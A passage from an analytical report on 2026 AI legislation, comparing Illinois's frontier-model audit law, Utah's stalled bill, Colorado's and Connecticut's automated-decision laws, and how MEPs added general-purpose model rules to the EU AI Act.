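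The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on 21 May, with only Republicans voting no. The House passed it 110–0 on 27 May (Governing, *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*, 2026), two weeks after the announcement. Democrats could have passed it alone, but the amendments probably helped make the vote so lopsided. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July with Anthropic's representatives present, and blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass a similar law.

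### What the Illinois law requires

The table compares the text that the Illinois Senate passed with the version of Utah's HB 286 that its sponsor proposed in January 2026.

| Feature | Illinois SB 315 | Utah HB 286 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | About the same, plus those large developers' own chatbots if they have a million monthly users |
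| Duty or limit on release | Publish and follow a safety framework; no limit on release | Publish and follow a safety plan and a child protection plan; no limit on release |
| Audits | Yearly from 2028 | None |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours, or 24 for an imminent threat to life | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat to life |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
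| Enforcer | Attorney general; the emergency management agency can fine developers for not filing | Attorney general |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at $1 billion of property damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. WTOP wrongly reported the property damage figure as $1 million. At that level, a single large theft by an AI system acting alone could have counted as a catastrophe. New York's final RAISE Act requires no audits, though WTOP reported that the state requires one when a developer becomes large enough.

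The starting date also causes confusion because the duties begin at different times. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Large developers must file their ownership details from then on, but they don't need a framework or an audit until 2028. The incident-reporting section has no later date, so that duty appears to start in 2027 as well. It applies to the same narrow list of incidents as in California and New York.

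Two less noticed clauses in the Illinois bill deal with other governments' rules. One stops cities such as Chicago from regulating frontier models. The other lets a developer comply by following a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule requires audits that are at least roughly as strict. Weak federal guidance therefore can't replace the Illinois audits, although an act of Congress could still override them.

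### How the yearly audit works

A developer has to hire its first auditor by 2028 or within 90 days of becoming large enough to need one, whichever is later. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, and any other material the auditor reasonably needs. To protect its secrets, the developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and take no copies or notes.

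The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where and why it departed from the requirements, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. Illinois therefore depends less on insiders than California does.

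The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, as in California's voluntary scheme. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that developers have also given outside evaluators very little time. The Illinois law is firmer on access than on time, since it sets no minimum length for an audit.

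The audit is also limited to a developer's compliance with the part of the act on frameworks and disclosures. The duty to report incidents is in a different part, so an auditor won't directly check whether the company has reported everything it should. The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe. Wisor pointed out that a company could promise to do four things, do all four, pass its audit and still release something risky. He wants outside evaluators to judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release.

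### The fight over the audits

Jeremy Kudon runs the American Innovators Network, the lobby group that had campaigned against the RAISE Act. He argued that audits would drain money from start-ups with few or no lawyers. That objection is weak, because only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to hire an auditor. He argued more convincingly that $500 million would come to seem small as the industry grew, and that companies adapting other developers' models might meet the compute threshold.

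The wording gives him some support. It counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, and doesn't clearly say that the same company must have done both. A start-up that adapted a very large open model might therefore count as a frontier developer. But the start-up would only have to publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents, and the act's main penalties wouldn't apply to it.

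TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, had a more serious complaint. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on 20 May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) similarly argued that nobody yet had the infrastructure for credible audits. According to Capitol News Illinois, Didech replied that small specialist firms and the big international accounting firms could already do the audits.

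Both sides have a case. Even without a national standard for AI safety, an auditor can check whether a company ran a test it had promised to run. The auditor would find it much harder to judge whether the company had "substantially complied" with a vague promise to manage risk. Illinois chose to start audits two years sooner than the ones dropped from SB 53 would have started, and without a register of auditors like California's.

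OpenAI and Anthropic had less to fear from the bill because they already had to meet similar requirements in California. Most of the added burden therefore came from the audits, which cost little compared with the companies' revenue. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* that the state would no longer have to take companies' word for their compliance. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 only after Wiener removed the audits, but it supported the Illinois bill, which required them, and asked for changes to the details.

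OpenAI's support surprised some of its critics. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the campaign group Encode, told Politico he would have expected the company to lobby for a bill without audits that copied the California and New York laws. He thought its position in Illinois looked like a deliberate change of approach after earlier tactics had failed. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had backed a very different bill in the same legislature.

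### The bill to limit developers' liability

Senator Bill Cunningham, another Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). It would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused more than $1 billion of property damage. A developer would have qualified only if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

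Suppose a developer carelessly skips a test, and its model then helps someone make a chemical weapon that kills 200 people. Under ordinary law, the victims' families could argue that the developer was negligent. Under SB 3444, they would have had to prove recklessness, which is much harder. Oddly, the bill would have given the developer no special protection if the same weapon had killed 60 people and injured nobody else.

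OpenAI argued that this approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The legal scholars interviewed in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) were just as critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that courts don't usually consider the defendant's state of mind in cases about highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get nearly total protection in return for a very weak requirement, since the bill had no means of enforcing the safety plan.

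Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would have required safety and child protection plans and made developers liable when their models seriously harmed a child. Munis's experts thought SB 3444 unlikely to pass. It had a committee deadline of 24 April, and press accounts of the session's AI laws report no vote on it, so it most likely stalled in committee. By mid-May, OpenAI had endorsed SB 315.

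SB 315 did not change existing liability law. It gives victims no new right to sue, which suited the developers, but it states that its duties do not limit anyone's rights under other laws. The bill includes neither OpenAI's liability shield nor the new liability that Anthropic had been willing to accept for harm to children.

### OpenAI's case for matching state laws

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls the company's strategy "reverse federalism". If several big states pass nearly the same law, developers can follow one set of rules across the country, and Congress can later turn those rules into a national standard. Legislators estimated that California, New York and Illinois had about 20 percent of the country's people but 40 percent of its AI market. Since a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for each state, the three laws can affect what it does everywhere.

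In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Lehane said he had modelled the plan on data privacy, where technology lobbyists secured near-identical laws in many states. Privacy advocates saw those laws as gifts to the industry, mainly because individuals couldn't sue under them. The precedent weakens his argument that state laws will lead to a federal one, because Congress never passed a federal version of the privacy laws.

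Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum, a news service, argued in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) that a federal AI bill based on the New York and Illinois laws would meet less resistance because OpenAI and Anthropic had already helped shape those laws.

Later states don't have to keep to the common text, and so far each has added to it. New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents and created an office, and Illinois added audits. Kudon complained that the audits broke an understanding that all three states would follow the same framework. But *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published nine days after Pritzker signed the bill, lists independent audits among the essential parts of a national standard, although neither California nor New York required them. Lehane also warned against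 "policy creep" and wrote that states should leave national-security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts. His standard can therefore become stricter, but mainly in ways that OpenAI is prepared to accept.

It's also unclear how long OpenAI has had this strategy, and "reverse federalism" may partly be a name that Lehane gave to events after they happened. Lehane claimed particular success in shaping the California and New York laws through their governors. Calvin agreed that the company had helped to weaken both laws, but he described its work before Illinois as "extremely reactive and haphazard". Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one group had engineered his decisions. OpenAI had also publicly asked California to accept compliance with the European code, without success.

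Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, welcomed SB 315 but worried that its modest requirements could become the long-term norm. This is the main risk for anyone who wants stronger rules, because once three large states and the leading developers have settled on a text, a legislator who wants stricter ones has to explain why their state should be different.

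### How the Utah bill stalled

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, introduced HB 286 for Utah's 2026 session. He claimed that 90 percent of the state's voters supported it, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. A House committee approved the bill unanimously, PYMNTS reports.

PYMNTS (2026) also called the bill modest, which is fair on audits and fines. But it went further on incidents than any of the three enacted laws. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights within 15 days, even if nobody had been hurt. California and New York had both removed a similar rule before their laws were final. The Utah bill would also have protected employees in any job who reported dangers, while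 California and Illinois protect only those whose work involves assessing or managing the risks.

In a one-sentence memo on 12 February, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it considered unfixable and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The office sent the memo to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reports that White House officials had already spoken to Fiefia several times, urging him to drop the bill and telling him that no changes would make it acceptable.

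The Trump administration never publicly explained its objections to Utah's HB 286. Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the Senate, told reporters that the White House had raised national-security concerns, but he didn't elaborate when KUER (2026) asked what they were. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had exempted child safety, one of the bill's two main subjects. A parents' group, ParentsRISE!, wrote to the governor and legislative leaders to support the bill and complained about the lack of specific objections (Route Fifty, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, 2026).

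Fiefia still got the bill to the House floor, where he spoke about a teenager who had died by suicide after using a chatbot. Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader, then moved to "circle" the bill, that is, to set it aside without a vote. Utah Public Radio (2026) reports that he did so days after the White House memo and that the bill never received a final vote.

Later coverage says that Fiefia withdrew the bill. Both descriptions could be accurate if he stopped trying to revive it after Snider set it aside, but "withdrew" makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was. White House pressure is the best explanation for the bill's failure, because the committee vote had been unanimous and the opposition that became public afterwards came from Washington. This evidence isn't proof, since Republican leaders may have had their own doubts.

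The White House had this influence because Utah's leaders were Republicans. Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules, so the administration couldn't block the bill itself and had to persuade legislators to drop it. A similar memo would have had little effect on Illinois Democrats, and Pritzker criticised the president at the signing. The three months between the two bills may also have mattered. By May, Trump was considering a new order on how developers should report powerful models to federal officials, which made state reporting rules look less at odds with his own policy.

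Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in the 2027 session. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah legislators are considering compulsory audits, but worry about companies choosing their own auditors and about expanding government. Fiefia said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, though his own bill covers them. He was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year, so he may see the Utah bill as a stopgap.

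### Copying, learning and pressure

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Charles Shipan and Craig Volden, 2008) examined how anti-smoking rules spread among 675 American cities. It separated learning, where officials look at how a policy has worked elsewhere, from imitation, where they copy a leading government without waiting for results. Imitation had a shorter-lived effect than learning. Cities also competed economically with their neighbours, and state governments could pressure them.

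Illinois mostly imitated SB 53 and the RAISE Act. When its legislature voted, SB 53 had been in force for less than five months and the rewritten RAISE Act had not yet taken effect, so there was hardly any evidence about whether either law made AI safer. But legislators did have political evidence, since two governors had signed this kind of text and the big developers had put up with it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set. Coordination fits the evidence better than three legislatures reaching the same wording separately, since OpenAI and the Secure AI Project both worked on more than one of the laws.

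Economic competition may help explain why the audits survived in Illinois. Lehane said Newsom and Hochul had been particularly sensitive to the risk of losing AI business. Illinois has far fewer AI companies, so Pritzker had less AI business to lose.

Fiefia's bill also copied from other bills. It shares most of its definitions with SB 53. Its combination of safety and child protection plans also appears in Didech's earlier bill and in SB 3261, which suggests that the same outside groups were offering a draft in both Utah and Illinois. Federal pressure then stopped the bill. Fiefia has called the states "laboratories of democracy", but if Utah adopts audits in 2027, it will again be copying rather than learning from results, because the first Illinois audits won't begin until 2028.

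## Why was Colorado's AI law replaced, and why did Connecticut's take several attempts?

The sponsors of Colorado's 2024 AI law and the Connecticut bills that shared its text were initially concerned with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. They worried that software for screening job applicants, borrowers or tenants might treat people worse because of their race, sex or disability. The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on about five companies, but almost any employer, bank, landlord or hospital in Colorado might use this kind of software. So opposition was broad, and both governors shared some of the objections. Colorado repealed its law before it took effect. Connecticut failed to pass a bill in 2024 and 2025, then passed one in 2026.

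### How Colorado came to go first

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of Colorado's Senate, sponsored SB 24-205. He had worked with James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, on identical bills that other states or Congress could copy, according to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). As the Colorado bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, announced he would veto Maroney's. Rodriguez then had to choose between dropping his bill and going ahead alone. Others, including the administration of Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, urged him to set up a task force instead. He went ahead, and the bill passed the Senate 28–7 and the House 41–22, with about six House Democrats voting no.

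The law covered AI systems that play a substantial part in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, loans, housing and medical care. Developers and deployers (the businesses that use the systems) had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, whether or not anyone intended it. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer that supplied the required documents was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise.

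Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations", warning of a complex compliance regime and a patchwork of state laws. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that he was comfortable with the bill because it would not take effect for a few years, which left time to change it. The final text moved the start date from October 2025, in an earlier draft, to February 2026. The late start probably helped Rodriguez get the bill signed, and it gave the law's opponents 21 months to work on a replacement.

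The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, complained that the law's definition of AI could cover all software. It also argued that people would appeal any decision they disliked, since they couldn't know whether discrimination had caused it. Discrimination is indeed hard for a rejected applicant to detect, because they see one decision and it usually shows up only across many. That difficulty is also the best reason to make the company check for discrimination.

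### Delays, a working group and a lawsuit

Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025. Polis called a special session that August, partly to try again, but legislators only delayed the law to 30 June 2026. In the meantime, he had backed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) points out. EPIC, a privacy group, opposed the ban. A working group appointed by Polis published a replacement draft in March 2026.

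In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, claiming it violated the First Amendment and the constitutional right to equal protection. The Justice Department, which had set up a task force on President Trump's orders to challenge state AI laws, asked to join the case. On 27 April, a federal court barred Colorado from enforcing the law, with both sides' agreement.

Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Under the agreement, xAI could wait to make that request until 28 days after the state finished writing its rules, including the rules for any replacement law. Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026) calls this a 14-day stay, which makes it sound much shorter than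 it was.

The working group's draft was already a month old when the lawsuit was filed, so the lawsuit didn't start the rewrite, but it changed what would happen if the talks failed. Until late April, businesses had a strong reason to compromise because the original law would take effect on 30 June without a deal. After the order, the state could not enforce that law, which left Rodriguez with little leverage.

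Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and said that 98 percent of it came from the working group. The Senate voted 34–1 for it on 7 May and the House 57–6 two days later, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Rodriguez calls his original law "pretty aggressive" and says he may have been "a little bit ahead of my time".

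### What the replacement removed and kept

| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Risk management | Deployers must run a programme | None |
| Impact assessments | Every year | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of finding discrimination | None |
| Developer's documents | Training data, uses and discrimination risks | Training data, uses, known limits and instructions for human review |
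| Notice that software is in use | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public posting is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | A chance to appeal | An explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Start date | February 2026, then June 2026 | January 2027 |

Suppose a landlord's screening software gives an applicant a low score because her file includes someone else's eviction. Under the new law, the landlord must tell applicants beforehand about the software. If the landlord rejects her, he has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. She can have the false eviction corrected and ask for a review by a trained person who can overrule the decision. She can't demand a correction to the score itself, because the right to correction covers facts, not predictions.

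These rights would help her, but nobody has to check whether the software rejects Black applicants more often than white ones. The yearly assessment was meant to catch that. State discrimination law still applies, so she could sue, though she would first need some reason to suspect a pattern. For businesses, though, the law firm Jones Walker thinks some of the remaining duties may be harder to carry out than the old ones, because a company has to meet them for each decision (*The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026).

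The replacement also removed a legal defence that careful companies had wanted. Under the 2024 law, a company could defend itself by showing that it followed a recognised risk-management standard and had found and fixed its own violations. Without that defence, companies have one less incentive to test their systems.

The new law is arguably tougher on liability. It divides fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases, and Holland & Knight (2026) highlights a clause that voids contract terms protecting a company from the cost of its own discrimination. A software vendor therefore can't use its contract to make a landlord pay for bias the vendor built in. The bill as introduced, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), makes the vendor liable only when the customer used the software as intended.

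A law that covers many businesses attracts many requests for special treatment. Under the introduced text, lenders could meet the notice rules with the notices that federal credit law already requires, and insurers could rely on an existing state rule about algorithms, which avoids duplication. The exemption for hospitals and other health-care bodies is harder to justify because it is based on their being subject to HIPAA, which mainly protects the privacy of medical records. They would still have to give patients a general notice and explain automated decisions about financial assistance. The Colorado Hospital Association supported the bill.

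### The dispute over the right to cure

A right to cure gives a business time to fix a violation before the state can penalise it. Under SB 26-189, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, he must send a notice and wait 60 days. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026), the right doesn't cover knowing or repeated violations and ends on 1 January 2030.

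Ordinary businesses risked large fines because the maximum is $20,000 per violation. If a court counted each applicant as a separate violation, an employer that failed to notify 100 applicants could owe $2 million. That is twice the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53, which was written for companies that might be a thousand times larger.

The working group couldn't settle the question and left it out of its draft. Rodriguez told Colorado Politics that the three-year limit was the only change he had asked for, because he didn't think businesses should have the right indefinitely. Adam Burrows of Range Ventures, a venture capital firm, supported the rest of the bill but objected to the limit. He said a start-up founded two years later would be as unsure about which disclosures applied to it as companies are now.

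A permanent right to cure would let a company ignore the law until the attorney general noticed, then comply without penalty, though Burrows is right that there will always be inexperienced companies. The exception for knowing violations only partly prevents this, because the attorney general would have to prove what the company knew. It's also unclear how a late notice helps someone who has already lost an apartment. The bill as introduced required the attorney general to report each January, starting in 2028, on how often companies got a cure period and failed to use it, so legislators should have some evidence before the right expires.

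### How the shared text spread and who attacked it

Maroney helped lead the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, where legislators from both parties and dozens of states compared drafts. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, convened the group. The idea was to answer the industry's complaint about conflicting state laws by getting many states to pass roughly the same law.

The Colorado and Connecticut bills of 2024 were the clearest product of this approach, and critics attacked them from both sides. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun that the Colorado bill "basically has its origins" in a model bill from Workday, a human-resources software company. Workday said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut and other states but not Colorado. Rodriguez said Connecticut's bill had influenced his, so Workday's wording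 may have reached Colorado through Connecticut. Scherer still thought the bill was as good as he could have hoped for, despite its weak enforcement and broad exemptions.

Unlike most of the industry, Workday welcomed Colorado's law and hoped other states would adopt the same approach. Ruthie Barko of TechNet warned that Colorado might end up alone with its rules. She was largely right, at least for the next two years, since every bill modeled on Colorado's law failed in 2025.

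A weakness of shared bill text is that its main benefit to business, a single set of rules, arrives only after several states have passed it, while the first state faces the political backlash immediately. Lamont's veto threat in 2024 hurt Rodriguez as well as Maroney, and Colorado then became the obvious state to sue.

### What Maroney gave up and gained

Maroney's second attempt passed the Connecticut Senate in 2025 after a last-minute deal. Lamont, who worried that regulation would hurt business, threatened another veto, and the House declined to vote on the bill. For the third attempt, SB 5, Maroney held a joint press conference with the attorney general, William Tong, at the start of the 2026 session, and later replaced the whole bill with a version agreed with Lamont (CT Mirror, 2026).

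He narrowed the discrimination provisions most. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note that SB 5 requires no risk assessments or internal governance and doesn't use the disputed term "algorithmic discrimination". Its rules on automated decisions cover only employment. Before a decision, employers must tell people that they use an automated tool, what it is called, and which personal data it relies on. SB 5 has no equivalent of Colorado's right to human review.

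Maroney kept some of the original aim by amending the state's existing discrimination law. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an employer can't defend itself by blaming the software, and a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias and how it responded to the results. This gives employers a reason to test without requiring it. Connecticut also set tighter limits on cures. The attorney general may offer 60 days to fix a problem, but only for violations up to the end of 2027. Because the notice duties apply to tools deployed from October 2027, the cure period in practice covers about three months.

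The new bill also included a few provisions on frontier models. They protect employees who work on catastrophic risk at companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and require the largest of these companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 2027. The definitions closely follow those in SB 53, but Connecticut requires no safety framework or incident reports. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, which is negligible for these companies. A court order to stop retaliating against an employee would matter more, and an appeal can't suspend it.

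The deal with Lamont put his own proposals into the bill, including limits on young people's use of social media, rules for chatbots, and a "regulatory sandbox" where companies could test products under lighter rules. On the sandbox, the law requires officials only to draw up a plan and recommend legislation by January 2028. But Lamont could no longer veto SB 5 without also vetoing his own child-safety measures.

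Those measures also seem to have changed the debate. Senators had spent hours discussing the bill's effects on business, while much of the House discussion was about children and the urgency of acting. Several Republicans said the changes had dealt with their worries about small firms. Another Republican, Bill Buckbee, remained sceptical and called the effort to protect children online "theater". The Senate passed the bill 32–4 and the House 131–17.

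The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 5 at a committee hearing in March and asked Lamont on 7 May to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast. It warned of fragmented regulation, the argument that had persuaded him before. He signed the bill anyway on 27 May, though some accounts say 29 May, the day his office announced it.

### Does a reluctant signature only postpone the fight?

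Governor Jared Polis wanted changes to Colorado's AI law when he signed it, and the legislature took it up in each of the next two years until he got them. Connecticut had no such law to replace, because State Senator James Maroney's earlier bills had not passed. Parts of his SB 5 took effect on 1 October 2026, before any of the duties in Colorado's law applied.

But Rodriguez still gained by going first. Businesses that disliked his strict law needed a replacement before it took effect, and the one they accepted covers seven kinds of decision, from education to insurance, while Connecticut's law covers one. He might have kept more of the original law if it had been due to start sooner, since each delay made it less believable that it would ever take effect. However, Polis might have vetoed a bill with an early start date, which would have left Rodriguez in Maroney's position.

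A governor's agreement also doesn't bind anyone else. *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* (Grande, 2026) reports that business groups were still asking Colorado's attorney general in October 2026 to revise his draft rules and allow more time. He adopted the final rules in late November, which gave xAI 28 days to ask for an injunction. EPIC thinks the rewrite of the law may have disposed of some or all of xAI's claims by removing many of the provisions at issue. If xAI files anyway, businesses will have to comply from 1 January 2027, but the attorney general won't be able to penalise them until two weeks after the court rules.

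## What can legislators change where the executive drafts the laws?

Rodriguez and Maroney could introduce their own bills, but a member of the European Parliament (MEP) can't. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts almost every EU law. The Parliament and the Council, where the 27 national governments sit, then amend the draft, and both must agree before it can take effect.

MEPs have still changed AI law a great deal. The Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The final law has binding rules for them, in large part because two MEPs refused to give them up. But the Commission decides when to reopen a law, and it can withdraw a proposal while MEPs are working on it.

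### What a rapporteur does

MEPs can ask the Commission to propose a law. If a majority of all members support the request, the Commission has to answer, but it can refuse if it gives reasons. Ordinary resolutions carry even less weight. In November 2026, MEPs voted 405–133 for a non-binding resolution that sought an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

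An individual MEP has far more influence after the Commission proposes a law than before. The committee in charge appoints a rapporteur, who writes a draft report listing changes to the Commission's text. Other members add their own amendments, sometimes thousands. Each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for it. The rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs merge rival amendments into "compromise amendments" that a majority can support. The rapporteur usually writes the first version and chooses which groups to build the majority from.

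Once Parliament has approved a position, the rapporteur takes it into a "trilogue", a closed negotiation with the Council and the Commission. The rapporteur can't promise anything that Parliament's other political groups will later vote down, which limits what the rapporteur can concede but makes a refusal more believable.

### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and border control, and left most other AI alone. A model with no particular purpose didn't fit this scheme. A small company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would have to meet the duties, even if it knew little about how the model worked.

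Two committees shared the file, so it had two rapporteurs. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, represented the internal market committee. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who had chaired Parliament's special committee on AI, represented the civil liberties committee. They published their draft report in April 2022, and members proposed more than 3,000 amendments.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A week later, the national governments adopted a position that left the Commission to decide afterwards which high-risk duties general-purpose systems should meet. MEPs were still negotiating, so they had time to write detailed rules for what they called foundation models. The committees approved the text 84–7 in May 2023, with 12 abstentions. The full Parliament approved it 499–28 on 14 June, with 93 abstentions.

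| Version | Which models | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None as such | None specific to models | None specific to models |
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | Assess and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts, register the model | Binding, with fines |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | All foundation models | Publish "model cards" describing each model | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first |
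| Final law, 2024 | All general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation and copyright rules for all; testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the largest | Binding, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

By autumn 2023, the negotiators were moving towards stricter duties for only the most capable models. Then France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 the following year.

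France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government, of any size, to block the law. A blocking minority in the Council requires at least four countries with more than 35 percent of the EU's population, and these three had about 47 percent. Parliament was also short of time, because failure to agree in December would have pushed the talks towards the European elections of June 2024.

Benifei and Tudorache held out for binding rules, and the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. The governments accepted legal duties on models, and Parliament agreed to limit the demanding ones to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though a developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate smaller models and change the threshold without a new law, a power that California's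 SB 53 reserves for the legislature.

The threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. At the chip speed and $2 hourly price in the SB 1047 example, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, so the European rules can apply to much smaller developers. But Parliament lost the requirement to involve independent experts, and it gave up its complete ban on live facial recognition by police, accepting exceptions for cases such as terrorist threats. MEPs approved the final law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

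### What the lobbying documents show

The best evidence concerns OpenAI, because TIME obtained Commission records under freedom of information rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a first meeting in June 2022, where OpenAI staff worried that officials would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September, OpenAI argued in a seven-page paper sent to Commission and Council officials that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT's model, was "not a high-risk system" in itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses.

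In the paper, OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. It thought labelling AI-generated content would be enough. Parliament's June 2023 text left the amendment out. The text also included an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions, close to what OpenAI had wanted for uses such as drafting job descriptions. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, concluded that OpenAI "got what they asked for".

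That is true of the text, but the documents don't show that OpenAI caused the changes. The company sent its paper to the Commission and the Council, whereas Parliament wrote the text in question. Google and Microsoft had also been lobbying for the heaviest duties to fall on whoever used a model for a high-risk purpose. Parliament also wrote separate duties for foundation models, so OpenAI was still subject to regulation. A spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported this new category.

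The evidence on Europe's own developers is more circumstantial. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, argued publicly in November 2023 that the law should regulate products rather than models. Aleph Alpha, then Germany's best-known model developer, took a similar view. Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs, was advising Mistral and held shares in it. The French and German governments took nearly the same position as these companies, and both wanted national champions that could compete with American firms. Lobbying probably strengthened a preference the governments already had.

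Mistral's case looked weaker in February 2024, when it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested in the company. Several MEPs complained that arguments for protecting European start-ups had helped American companies.

### The advisers who negotiated the text

MEPs settle the main disputes in trilogues, but their staff negotiate most of the wording in technical meetings beforehand. Kai Zenner ran the office of Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who followed the AI Act for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). Zenner took part in the technical talks and published many of the drafts on his own website, which let outsiders follow an otherwise mostly closed process. Politico put him on its 2023 list of the most influential people in Brussels.

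Zenner argued that regulating large models would help small European firms. Only the original developer knows how it trained a model, so if the law placed no duties on that developer, the firms building on the model would be responsible for risks they couldn't inspect. This argument was useful in a pro-business party and may have helped keep the EPP supporting the foundation-model rules. But staff negotiate collectively and in private, so outsiders can't tell which clauses were his.

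Benifei's adviser, Laura Caroli, also helped negotiate the act. She later became one of the best-informed commentators on attempts to change it, though the act was partly her own work.

### How the Commission ended the liability proposal

Voss had been trying since 2020 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to get compensation. In October of that year, Parliament voted 626–25, with 40 abstentions, for his request that the Commission propose a law. He wanted operators of high-risk AI to be liable even if they had done nothing wrong, and to carry insurance.

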